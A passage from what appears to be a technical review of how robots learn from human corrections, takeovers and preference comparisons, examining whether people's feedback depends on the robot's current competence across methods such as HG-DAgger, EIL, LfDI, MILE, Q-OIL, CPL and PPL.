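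Wang and colleagues measured effort by the forces that people applied to the arm. Across the six groups, people who put more effort into a correction tended to place the shape slightly more precisely, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.18. These correlations describe how people corrected the arm after deciding to do so, so they don't show whether effort affected when people decided. A version of the experiment in which people stopped the arm with a button, and an experimenter then placed the shape, would remove most of the physical work. If people still waited longer with the weak robot, effort could not be the reason.

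How the effect changes over the session could also help show whether people's expectations come from watching the robot. If they do, the two groups should start out alike and then diverge, so leaving out the early placements should make the difference larger. But the gap in unnecessary corrections is 7.8 percentage points over the whole session and 7.0 points without the first 32 placements. People may have formed their expectations within the first few placements, too quickly for this comparison to detect. A plot of the corrections to each placement in turn would be more informative.

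### Predicting the moment of a correction

In their follow-up, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a model to predict whether and when a person would correct the arm. Most earlier methods assume that people become more likely to step in as the robot's path becomes less efficient. The new model also used other features, including how well the arm's direction matched the motion a person might expect, how legible the motion was, and how smoothly the arm moved. It generally predicted corrections better than a model that used only efficiency, particularly late corrections.

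They conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion as well as on the current state. This is plausible, but both models had access to the whole motion, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of history. History within a single placement would not violate the independence assumption if the designer included it in the state, as with the user who disliked Cobot repeating a roll call.

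A robot's record over earlier placements is different, because a person can learn about the robot's policy from it. The model omits this record, even though the people who supplied its data had watched robots that succeeded at very different rates. The recent success rate would be easy to add as another feature. If adding it improved the predictions for equally good motions, that would be further evidence that competence affects when people step in.

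The omission could matter in practice because Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald also use the timing of a correction to estimate where the person wants the arm to go. They combine it with where she takes hold of the arm and the direction in which she first pushes it. This gave a better estimate of the goal than timing or position alone, except when they included the very latest corrections, and it could let a robot start helping before she has finished pushing. But if people correct a robot sooner once it has become competent, a model trained on its clumsy early behaviour will misinterpret the timing and may choose the wrong goal. Algorithms that learn from takeovers face a similar problem.

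Once people had let go of the arm, timing added nothing to the estimate, because they usually released it very close to the right hole. A robot that can wait until the correction ends can avoid the problem by ignoring the timing and using the position where the person left the arm. The 2025 paper similarly advises relying mainly on the correction itself, and less on the motion before it, when the robot is weak.

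### Teachers who give demonstrations

People who teach by demonstration also react to how well the robot performs. Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay studied this in *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers* (2021). According to Wang and colleagues, an incompetent robot made people trust both the robot and their own teaching ability less. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), 11 people taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. Four of them partly blamed its mistakes on their own demonstrations, for instance because they thought they had skipped a move.

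People may also be lenient with a weak robot because they blame themselves for its failures. A person who thinks she taught it badly may wait to see whether it recovers before she takes over. In the study with the arm, participants believed that the robot was learning from their corrections, so those with the weak robot might have blamed themselves when it kept failing. But teachers who lose confidence don't necessarily act differently, so evidence about how they feel can't replace a comparison of their demonstrations or corrections.

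A robot's competence probably causes fewer problems for learning from demonstrations than for learning from corrections. A demonstration shows the target behaviour, which stays the same however badly the robot has been doing. The robot's competence can change which part of the task the teacher demonstrates, but this can be helpful. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes how teachers who know what a robot has learned can concentrate on the parts it still has trouble with, so that it needs fewer demonstrations. However, the robot must not treat the parts people demonstrate most often as the most important.

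To fit their corrections to a robot's competence, teachers need an accurate idea of what it can do. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), robots gave their teachers feedback during the lessons. When the robot started with a biased idea of the task, this feedback helped it learn better. When the robot had no such bias, or could not learn the task, the feedback did not improve its learning but still gave teachers a more accurate idea of the robot.

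Robots can also give a false impression of learning, as in the three studies of scripted robots that Dallas and colleagues reviewed. In one of these, by Vollmer and colleagues, the robot's gaze made it look as if it was learning continuously, and people changed their demonstrations in response. Because the robot was scripted, their effort could not improve its later behaviour. Dallas and colleagues also cite this study as evidence that teachers may simplify their demonstrations when a robot appears to succeed. Three studies is a small number, and the review was not systematic, since Dallas and colleagues took all their papers from one article's reference list.

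They recommend recording separately when a robot updates its behaviour and when its teacher thinks it does. Wang and colleagues' arm never updated its behaviour, but participants had been told that it was learning in real time. The weak robot therefore seemed bad at learning as well as bad at the task, because it kept failing after dozens of corrections. People with the strong robot saw no improvement either, but they could more easily believe that their corrections were working.

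This makes it hard to tell whether people responded to the robot's competence or to its apparent failure to learn. The same question arose with the virtual dog that kept taking the same route. An experiment could separate the two by truthfully telling half the participants that the arm follows a fixed program. If those participants still corrected the strong robot's successes more often than the weak robot's, the cause could not be a belief about whether their teaching was working.

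## Learning from a person's decision to take control

DAgger avoids the question of when a person steps in, because the expert labels every state the robot visits. It looks for the policy that makes this average as small as possible:

J(π) = average of ℓ(π(s), π*(s)) over states drawn from d_π

Here d_π is the robot's state distribution, π*(s) is the expert's action, and ℓ measures how far the robot's action is from the expert's. As the robot learns, d_π changes but π* does not.

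Real experts may not be so consistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) argues that people act partly from memory, so an expert who meets the same state twice may label it differently. DAgger's procedure can also affect the labels. At each step, it randomly chooses whether to carry out the expert's action or the robot's. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues tried this on a driving task, with the probability of choosing the expert's action starting at 85 per cent and falling to 44 per cent by the fifth round. A driver whose steering works only some of the time may feel that the car is slow to respond, and overcorrect. In simulation, DAgger's driving became unstable in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels had got worse. If so, the expert's label for a state depended on how much control the robot had.

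### Taking the wheel

HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated") leaves it to the expert to decide when to take over. The system records her actions only while she is driving, and trains the robot to copy them. Kelly and colleagues write her decision as

g(x) = 1 if state x is outside the set of states she considers safe, and 0 if it is inside

A fixed set of safe states can't always explain when a person takes control, because whether a state is safe depends on the robot's current policy. Ten metres behind a parked car, for example, a person may leave the wheel alone if the robot has always swerved in time, but grab it if the robot has just hit a parked car.

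In the main experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 labels of ordinary driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained with HG-DAgger never collided or left the road. The policy trained with DAgger collided once and left the road once, and a policy that only copied demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing.

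HG-DAgger does not treat the expert's choice not to intervene as feedback, which protects it from some changes in her tolerance. If she becomes more patient, her label for a given state stays the same, but she labels different states. The robot then learns how to recover from the edge of the road but sees fewer examples of how to stay away from it.

The system also learns to estimate when the robot's policy is unreliable. It trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It sets a limit by averaging the disagreement at the moments when the expert took over, using only the last quarter of the takeovers because earlier ones were responses to a policy further from the final one. When a simulated run started above the limit, the car had 12 times as many collisions per metre as when it started below.

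### Silence as acceptance

During most of a supervised session, the person watches and does nothing. Spencer and colleagues developed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) to use those steps too. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, EIL treats states just before a takeover as bad and states without a takeover as good. It learns a cost function from these labels, then trains the robot to copy the expert's actions while keeping the cost low. The method assumes that the person steps in soon after trouble starts and is otherwise satisfied with what the robot does.

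A simple model shows what happens if she is more patient than the learner thinks. Call the gap the amount by which she considers her own action better than the robot's, and suppose that

P(takeover) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(gap − threshold))]

With a gap of 2, she takes control 73 per cent of the time if her threshold is 1, and 27 per cent of the time if it is 3. Suppose her threshold is really 3 but the learner uses 1. A takeover rate of 27 per cent then gives an estimated gap of 0, which would mean that the robot's action is as good as hers. Any error in the threshold produces an equal error in the estimated gap.

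The same mistake makes each silence look too reassuring. Suppose the learner considers a gap of 0 and a gap of 2 equally likely before it sees her response:

| Threshold | Chance of silence, gap 0 | Chance of silence, gap 2 | Belief in gap 0 after one silence | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | 73% | 27% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 3 (true) | 95% | 73% | 57% | 79% |

With a gap of 2 and the true threshold, five silences in a row have about a one in five chance of happening. The learner calculates that chance as about one in 700, so after five silences it assigns a probability close to 1 to a bad action being fine.

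The person compares the robot's action with her own, so the robot's policy affects how often she takes over in a given state, even if her threshold is fixed. Suppose her threshold is 1 and the robot chooses between an action with a gap of 2 and one as good as hers. She takes over on 68 per cent of visits if the robot takes the worse action nine times in ten, and on 32 per cent if it does so one time in ten. A learner that attributes her takeovers to the state will therefore treat the state as dangerous because the robot used to behave badly there.

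A learner that also takes the robot's action into account avoids this error. Once it knows the state and both actions, knowing the rest of the policy doesn't help it predict whether she will step in, so a rule with a fixed threshold technically satisfies the independence assumption. The assumption fails if her threshold changes with the robot's competence, as people's corrections to the robot arm in the previous section suggest, or if she acts on what she expects the robot to do next.

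### When takeovers come late

Zhu and colleagues deal with a changing threshold by asking the expert, after a takeover, to rate how late it was on a four-point scale. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, and a 2 means its mistake would have led to a crash within ten steps. A 3 means only immediate action could save the run, and a 4 means it was already too late to do so.

Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI) uses these ratings to decide which stretches of behaviour to compare. If the person took over during one stretch at a threshold of 3, the robot's errors had added up to more than 3. If she left another stretch alone at a threshold of 2, its errors came to less than 2, so the first stretch was worse. But if she took over during one stretch at 1 and left the other alone at 3, either could be worse, so LfDI leaves that pair out. It then fits a cost function to the usable pairs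 with the Bradley–Terry model.

Zhu and colleagues also added random noise to the expert's actions and trained the cost function to predict how much noise they had added. When they trained the cost function on the comparisons alone, the simulated car crashed or left the road in 99 per cent of highway runs.

Human experts supervised the car in three simulated driving tasks, and the differences were largest on the highway:

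| Method | Distance travelled (simulator units) | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| LfDI, with the target threshold as the label | 706 | 58% |
| LfDI, with the expert's own rating as the label | 928 | 34% |

The last two rows use the same method but give the learner different values for the expert's threshold. The third row uses the level the researchers asked the expert to aim for, and the fourth uses the level she said she actually applied. This is good evidence that knowing the person's threshold helps.

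EIL's result shows that a lack of intervention can be badly misleading. When takeovers came late, many of the steps that EIL counted as good were already part of the mistake, and it learned to drive fast and crash. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps before each takeover, but a long window also contains harmless steps. The test was difficult for EIL because the researchers deliberately raised the target threshold during training.

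LfDI's advantage was smaller in the other tasks. It completed 72 per cent of roundabout runs, while EIL and HG-DAgger each completed 61 per cent. At an intersection, it completed no more runs than HG-DAgger, but slightly fewer of its runs ended early.

The delays also affect HG-DAgger, which ignores the times when the person doesn't take over. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid, where a program played the expert, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on either early or late takeovers, using the same amount of data in each case. With the late takeovers, it earned 20 per cent less reward and its runs ended early about three times as often.

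LfDI still treats the lack of a takeover as evidence that the errors stayed below the threshold. If the expert was looking elsewhere, the lack of a takeover isn't evidence about the errors, and the system has no takeover to ask her about.

### What the person expects the robot to do

In Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, the person has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, so she relies on her own idea of what it will do. Their model of the decision is

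P(takeover | her action a, state s) = Φ(Q(s,a) − Q̂(s) − c)

Q̂(s) is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, turns the result into a probability. Without c, the formula is close to an advantage, because it compares her action with a baseline set by the behaviour she expects from the robot. Two people watching the same robot in the same state can therefore decide differently if one expects less of it. Unlike the rule with a fixed threshold, this model violates the independence assumption.

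The learner doesn't know the Q-values, so MILE needs a way round them. It assumes that the person chooses her own actions with a softmax rule, with their Q-values as the preferences. Then

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

where π_h is her policy, and the learner can replace differences in value with differences in log-probability. It trains two networks together. One learns her policy and will later control the robot, while the other learns her mental model of the robot. Both have to predict when she takes over, and the first also has to predict what she does. After a silence, the training pushes the first network to give more probability to the actions she expected, since she was apparently content with them.

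MILE had the best or joint best results in four simulated tasks, but a program produced the takeovers in those tasks using MILE's own formula. In a test with a real robot arm and a real person, the arm had to put an octagonal block through a tight hole. With MILE, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time after four rounds of three supervised attempts, while three imitation methods made little progress.

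Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the arm. The researchers' model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. People were in control 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so always predicting no takeover would have been right for 60 to 70 per cent of steps.

MILE accounts for a person's expectations of the robot but treats them as more stable than they probably are. Each round trains on all the data collected so far, and the mental model has no input for how far training has gone. In the first round, people had watched three attempts by a robot that could not do the task, and by the last round they might have seen it succeed repeatedly. The same mental model must fit takeovers from both periods. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that they assume the person's idea of the robot is accurate,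 and that their model does not account for people waiting to see whether a mistake gets worse.

The effort term c stays fixed too. For each task, the researchers set c by hand, along with a second number that controls how gradually the takeover probability rises. They set c to 60 for opening a drawer and 150 for pressing a button. In simulation, they chose c to keep takeovers below 30 per cent of steps. These values depend on the scale of each policy's log-probabilities, so they don't measure how much people minded the effort.

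### A robot that asks for help

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* takes the decision away from the person after the first two runs. In those runs the expert steps in when her action differs from the robot's by more than a set tolerance. The system, AIM, uses the data to train a score that predicts when she would want to step in:

- The expert's own action in a state gets a target of −1.
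- The robot's current action gets a target of +1 if it differs from hers by more than the tolerance.
- A further rule passes part of a high score back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask before it makes the mistake.

From then on, the robot asks for help when the score is in the top 5 per cent of scores for states it has handled by itself. The robot takes control back when its action is close enough to the expert's. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions get a target of +1, so the scores change with its policy. Methods that make the robot ask for help whenever it is in an unfamiliar situation can miss mistakes it makes in familiar ones.

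In a driving simulator, AIM reached the destination in 82 per cent of test runs, compared with 84 per cent for the expert and 61 per cent for HG-DAgger. The comparison gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. HG-DAgger's expert had to watch every step, so HG-DAgger got only about 900 labels, compared with AIM's 1,900. This is a fair way to count a person's time, but it gave AIM about twice as much expert data.

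The expert was a neural network that followed the tolerance rule exactly, and no people took part. With a human supervisor, the arrangement would remove most of the uncertainty about what silence means, because after the first two runs it usually means that the robot hasn't asked. The learner would again rely on DAgger's assumption that the expert's label for a state is fixed. But nobody may be watching when the robot fails to recognise a dangerous situation.

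### What real takeovers look like

The rules so far mostly assume that people react to a bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked this with eight people who supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers recorded about 200,000 steps. To judge the steps afterwards, they trained a reference policy and estimated how close each state was to success.

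The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The clearer difference was in recent progress, because people tended to step in after the robot had stopped getting closer to success. The researchers turned this into a model with one takeover probability when progress over the last k steps falls below a limit, δ, and another when it doesn't. They tested the model on takeovers they had held back:

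| Model | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The robot's recent progress was the best predictor of takeovers, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the instructions may partly explain why recent progress predicted takeovers.

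Feedback would depend on the robot's policy if people expected faster progress from a robot that had become good at the task. Stepping in after a stall isn't enough to make it policy-dependent, because a designer could account for the stall by including the last few seconds in the state. The researchers fitted a single δ to all tasks, participants and stages of training. Since the robot improved while people supervised it, fitting δ separately to early and late training would show whether people's tolerance had changed.

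How the supervisor is simulated affects which learning algorithm seems best. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and simulated supervisors then did the same. The progress model ranked the algorithms in the same order as the real people, which would happen by chance one time in 720. A simulated supervisor that reacted to bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it should have. The simulated results for MILE and AIM also relied on comparing actions, so they warrant caution.

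People's corrections were often poor as well. By the reference policy's estimate, finishing the task with their takeover actions would have taken about three times as many steps as with the best action, compared with about twice as many for their planned demonstrations. Depending on the participant, 52 to 70 per cent of corrections were better than what the robot was about to do. Some of the rest may have been part of a different but workable approach, such as grasping an object from the other side. Either way, these results fit poorly with MILE's assumption that a person steps in only if her own action seems clearly better.

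### Takeovers in training large robot models

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL, an algorithm for learning from imperfect corrections. It gives the robot a small bonus for each step under human control, which encourages it to explore what the person was doing. An ordinary reinforcement learner would pass some of that bonus back to the steps before the takeover, and so reward the mistakes that led the person to take over. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping a second estimate of future reward that leaves out the bonuses.

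The robot also receives a reward for completing the task, which doesn't depend on the person. When she doesn't take over, the robot gets neither a bonus nor a penalty. If her threshold for taking over changes, the robot gets bonuses at different moments, but the task reward stays the same, and the bonuses matter less as takeovers become rare. Q-OIL therefore needs fewer assumptions about the person than EIL or MILE, but it needs a reliable signal of success.

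The researchers used it to improve a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They adapted the model to each of two tasks with 25 demonstrations, then froze it and trained a smaller network to adjust its actions while a person supervised.

In the first task, a two-armed robot had to pick up a bottle and push it into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after training with Q-OIL, and in none after training with a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the takeovers. In the second task, the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts with Q-OIL and three of ten with the other method, a difference that could easily be chance.

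In the backpack task, the person was in control for 18 per cent of training steps with Q-OIL and 25 per cent with the other method. In the pouring task, the figures were 11 and 24 per cent. Teegavarapu and colleagues rightly count this as a reduction in human effort. It is weaker evidence that the robot had improved, because the percentage would also fall if the supervisor became more patient.

### Showing people the robot's plan

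*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets people see what a policy is about to do and correct it without a robot present. The user holds a gripper with a smartphone attached. The phone sends its camera image to a server, which returns the policy's predicted movements, and the screen shows them as a row of virtual coins along the path the gripper would take. The user can follow the path while it looks right and record a correction where it looks wrong. The server trains the policy on equal shares of old demonstrations and new corrections, and the user sees the updated policy's predictions within minutes.

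Updating the robot soon after each correction helps people keep track of what it has learned. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, someone who has corrected a robot may assume that it won't make the same mistake again. If the robot updates only after a batch of corrections, the person may see it repeat the mistake and later find it hard to tell which correction worked.

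In RoboPocket, the choice of what to correct depends on the current policy by design. This doesn't cause EIL's problem, because RoboPocket learns only from the corrections and never treats an unrecorded moment as approval.

In a block-sorting task, 50 corrections with RoboPocket gave a score of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for a version of DAgger that used a real robot. With 20 trials each, these scores are too close to show a difference, but each RoboPocket correction took 56 seconds instead of 92.

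Fang and colleagues also compared the updated predictions with a display that kept showing the original policy. In seasoning pouring, the results varied much less with the updated display. In towel folding, corrections that an expert chose after watching videos of the robot's failures lowered the policy's score from 0.73 to 0.50, while corrections made with the updated display raised it to 0.88. This suggests that people give more useful corrections when they know what the policy currently does. But the study didn't test whether a user judges the same predicted path differently after seeing good paths than after seeing bad ones.

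The coins show movement but not force, so a user can't tell from them whether the robot will grip too hard. The states also come from a human hand, which may avoid problems that a robot would run into. Fang and colleagues therefore don't claim DAgger's theoretical guarantees for their system.

### Does modelling the threshold solve the problem?

Takeover rates alone reveal only the difference between the gap and the threshold. If a person takes over after 73 per cent of a robot's left turns in the morning and 27 per cent in the afternoon, the turns may have become 2 points better or the person may have become 2 points more patient. If a model lets both change freely, the rates can't determine which happened. MILE avoids this problem by fixing the effort term, AIM by fixing the tolerance, and the progress model by fixing δ. All three let feedback change with the policy but assume that the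 person's limit stays fixed.

That can still be an improvement. If the learner assumes a threshold of 1 and the true value is always 3, it underestimates every gap by 2, so it still ranks the actions correctly. But the ranking can be wrong if the threshold changes between actions. Suppose the robot tries the left turn when the threshold is 1 and the gap is 2, and she takes over 73 per cent of the time. Later it tries a right turn with a gap of 3, but her threshold has risen to 3, so she takes over only 50 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a threshold of 1 throughout will estimate a gap of 2 for the left turn and 1 for the right, and will prefer the right turn even though it is worse.

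A designer could let the threshold vary with the robot's recent success rate, but Zhu and colleagues' assumption conflicts with the robot arm study on whether the threshold rises or falls as that rate increases. A model that gets the direction wrong could do worse than one with a constant threshold.

The learner could instead measure the gap by asking the person what she would do at randomly chosen steps, whether or not she takes over. It could then estimate her threshold at that stage of training from how often she takes over at a given gap. Twenty steps with a gap of about 2 would be enough to estimate her takeover rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, and so to distinguish 27 per cent from 73. She would have to answer some questions while not in control, as in DAgger, but only occasionally. This method still assumes that she cares about the difference between the two actions, whereas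 the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study seem to have paid more attention to whether the robot was making progress.

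## Comparisons between behaviours, in robots and language models

A person who decides when to take over needs a threshold, and that threshold may change. Choosing between two behaviours doesn't require one, because the person applies the same standard to both. If the two trainers in the hall judged by exact advantages, one would give the left turn 5.4 and the other would give it −2.7. But each would score the right turn 3 points higher than the left, so by the Bradley–Terry formula each would choose the right turn 95 per cent of the time.

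Comparing two behaviours protects against changes in a person's judgement only if those changes affect both behaviours equally. A person who comes to value speed more and caution less will choose differently, whether or not her general standard changes. Her choice also depends on what she thinks she is comparing, and researchers disagree about what that is.

### Fitting a reward model to choices

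To find the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, an algorithm starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

−ln P(the behaviour the person chose)

If X's score is one point higher than Y's, the loss is 0.31 when someone chooses X and 1.31 when someone chooses Y, so surprising choices change the scores more. If 88 people in 100 choose X, the average loss is lowest when X's score is two points higher. A neural network usually computes the scores, so it can also score behaviours that nobody has compared.

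The algorithm assumes that people's standards don't change, because it uses the same scoring function for every choice, with no input for the date or what the person had watched beforehand. Suppose people choose X 88 per cent of the time in the morning but only 50 per cent after an afternoon with a different robot. The best single fit is 69 per cent, which puts X's score 0.8 points above the alternative's, and the model treats the change as noise.

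### Reward collected, or distance from the best

Most algorithms assume that people add up the reward each behaviour collects while they watch, a sum called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each behaviour falls short of the best available. For one step,

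regret = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

where the stars mean that the learner follows the best possible policy from then on. The regret of a longer stretch is the sum over its steps. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the values in between cancel, leaving

regret = V*(start) − [reward collected + V*(end)]

Put the delivery robot four metres from its dock, with 10 points for docking and a loss of 1 for each metre. V* at the start is 6. In one clip the robot drives two metres towards the dock, and in the other it drives two metres away:

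Towards: 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0

Away: 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4

Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return account predicts an even split. The regret account predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time. The figures match a pair of paths in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). According to the paper, the two accounts make the same predictions if both behaviours start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the episode, since the clips then leave out no later reward.

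The accounts can also favour opposite behaviours. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the impact, while another scrapes the wall and avoids a crash. The first car has the higher partial return because its crash hasn't happened yet, but it also has the higher regret, so the regret account favours the second car.

The choice of account affects what the robot learns. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step changes a loss of 1 per metre into a gain of 1. If the clips are equally long, both partial returns rise by the same amount and the predicted choices stay the same, so the comparisons can't show which reward is right. Yet a robot that gains a point per metre would earn the most by never docking. Under the regret account, adding the points would change the predictions because it changes which behaviour is best.

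### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the game, a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. It gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 for each move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught people these values, expressed as dollars, and let them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or were too inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

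| Model of people's choices | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better, though neither account did very well. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving every observed choice a probability of 57 per cent, and a loss of 0.62 by giving each one 54 per cent. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can do better on those answers than giving each option a probability of 50 per cent.

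In a second analysis, of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the path that left the van better placed relative to where it started. The partial return account can't explain this preference.

The researchers also fitted reward functions to subsets of the choices and computed the best policy for each function. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. This comparison gave the partial return model an advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help it. Without those pairs, its policy did worse than random driving.

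The study tests how people use a reward function they have learned, in a game they could practise. The regret account requires participants to recognise good behaviour, and Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find. People may find it even harder to judge the behaviour of a robot arm or a walking robot.

Regret of this kind is still policy-independent, because V* and Q* depend on the task and don't change as the robot learns. A person using it to judge the robot would give the left turn in the hall the same score on both mornings.

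### Learning a policy without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret account to skip the reward model. Their method, CPL, relies on a version of reinforcement learning that gives the learner a bonus for keeping its choices random. In that version, the best policy and its advantages determine each other:

Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = α × ln π*(a | s)

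where α sets the size of the bonus. The left side is the negative of the regret, so a behaviour's score is just α times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. MILE made a similar substitution to predict takeovers.

For one step and an α of 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers the right turn to the left is

π(right) / [π(right) + π(left)]

If the policy takes the right turn 60 per cent of the time and the left turn 30 per cent, the predicted chance that people choose the right turn over the left is 67 per cent. If people actually choose the right turn 95 per cent of the time, training changes the policy until it takes that turn about 20 times as often as the left.

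Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) can learn from old clips, whichever policy produced them, because it assumes that a person's choice depends only on the states, the actions and the best policy. That would be a big advantage over methods that need fresh feedback. CPL beat earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when the robot learned from measured positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison. But a program made the choices using estimated regret, so these tests covered only a judge that fits CPL's assumption.

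Hejna and colleagues also ran a small test with 100 or 500 human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored 109 on one hopping dataset, compared with 89 for a method that learns a reward first. On one walking dataset, CPL scored 48, compared with 72 for that method. They suggest that the one person who judged the walking clips followed a rule planned in advance, which may not have resembled regret.

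### Labelling each behaviour with its policy

An action's value depends on what the robot does next, and CPL scores every action as if the best policy would take over. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, replace this with

regret = V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

where π is the policy that produced the behaviour. The same action now gets a different score depending on who took it, so feedback that follows this formula is policy-dependent.

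The doorway on the right-hand route shows the difference. The right turn is worth 5 to a robot that can get through and 1 to a robot that keeps bumping into the frame, while the left turn is worth 2 to both. The best available value is 5:

| | Regret of the right turn | Regret of the left turn | Chance of preferring the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy follows, whichever robot turned | 0 | 3 | 95% |
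| Clumsy robot carries on | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Skilled robot carries on | 0 | 3 | 95% |

If half the comparisons show each robot, and people judge by what that robot will do, they choose the right turn 61 per cent of the time overall. Without data on which robot was shown, an algorithm will treat the difference between policies as chance. It will estimate that the right turn is only 0.45 points better than the left, although it is 3 points better for a robot that can use the doorway. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch.

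This policy dependence differs from the one in COACH, where the baseline also follows the current policy. For Cho and colleagues, the baseline follows the best policy, and only the value of carrying on follows the current one. The baseline cancels when two behaviours start from the same state, so comparing them can't show which kind of dependence is present. Such comparisons can still be wrong for a robot that has since learned to use the doorway.

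Their method, PPL, stores a record of the producing policy with each clip. They prove that

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α × D

where D adds up how much the producing policy's action probabilities differ from the best policy's over the steps that follow, with later steps counting for less. An action's score is therefore α × [ln π*(a | s) − D]. In training, PPL approximates D by looking a few steps further along the same clip. The extra term draws the learner towards the policy behind the preferred clip and away from the policy behind the other. If PPL doesn't look ahead at all, it becomes CPL.

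Cho and colleagues tested it on the same six arm tasks, with clips from policies of similar skill or from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. P-IQL, which learns a reward function first, doesn't use the policy labels either. Averaging their success rates over the six tasks gives:

| Clips | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skill, all pairs compared | 51% | 63% | 68% |
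| Similar skill, one comparison per clip | 51% | 69% | 72% |
| Mixed skill, all pairs compared | 34% | 52% | 57% |
| Mixed skill, one comparison per clip | 40% | 58% | 66% |

PPL beat CPL by 17 to 21 points when the clips came from policies of similar skill, and by 23 to 26 points when they came from a mixture. So most of its lead didn't depend on differences in skill between the policies. Its lead over P-IQL was smaller, and P-IQL won on the door-opening task in all four conditions.

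Often nobody knows which policy produced an old clip. Cho and colleagues tried assuming that the policy was certain to take the actions shown in the clip. Success fell slightly with clips of similar skill but a lot with clips of mixed skill, where the labels matter more.

Again, a program chose between the clips by estimated regret, and no people took part. The study shows that policy labels can help if judges consider what the robot will do next, but it did not test whether people do this. When a clip ends in front of the doorway, a viewer might imagine a robot driving through it, or this particular robot hitting the frame. An experiment could test this directly by showing all viewers the same clips, but telling half that the robot is clumsy and half that it is skilled.

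### Teaching people to compare as the algorithm expects

A designer can instead try to change how people choose. In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers used the van game again and tried three ways of making people's choices fit one account or the other. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

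In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each path, 43 saw the regret, and 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but the choices of each group that saw them fit the displayed quantity better than the control group's did. Showing these numbers isn't practical on a real robot, since a system that could display the regret would already know the reward function.

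The second experiment trained people to calculate either regret or partial return and use it to choose. Each of the three groups had ten people, who made 50 choices each. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended account better. Regret training also led to better learned policies, but partial return training didn't, even though the learning algorithm assumed partial return.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained people on the van and asked them to judge a spaceship in a game with different rewards. The partial return training carried over, but the regret training had no significant effect. They suspect that people were tired, because working out the best available route is harder than adding up points. People in the regret group also reported more trouble staying focused. This is a practical problem, because a designer would want to train people on a simple game and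 then have them judge a robot whose reward function nobody has written down.

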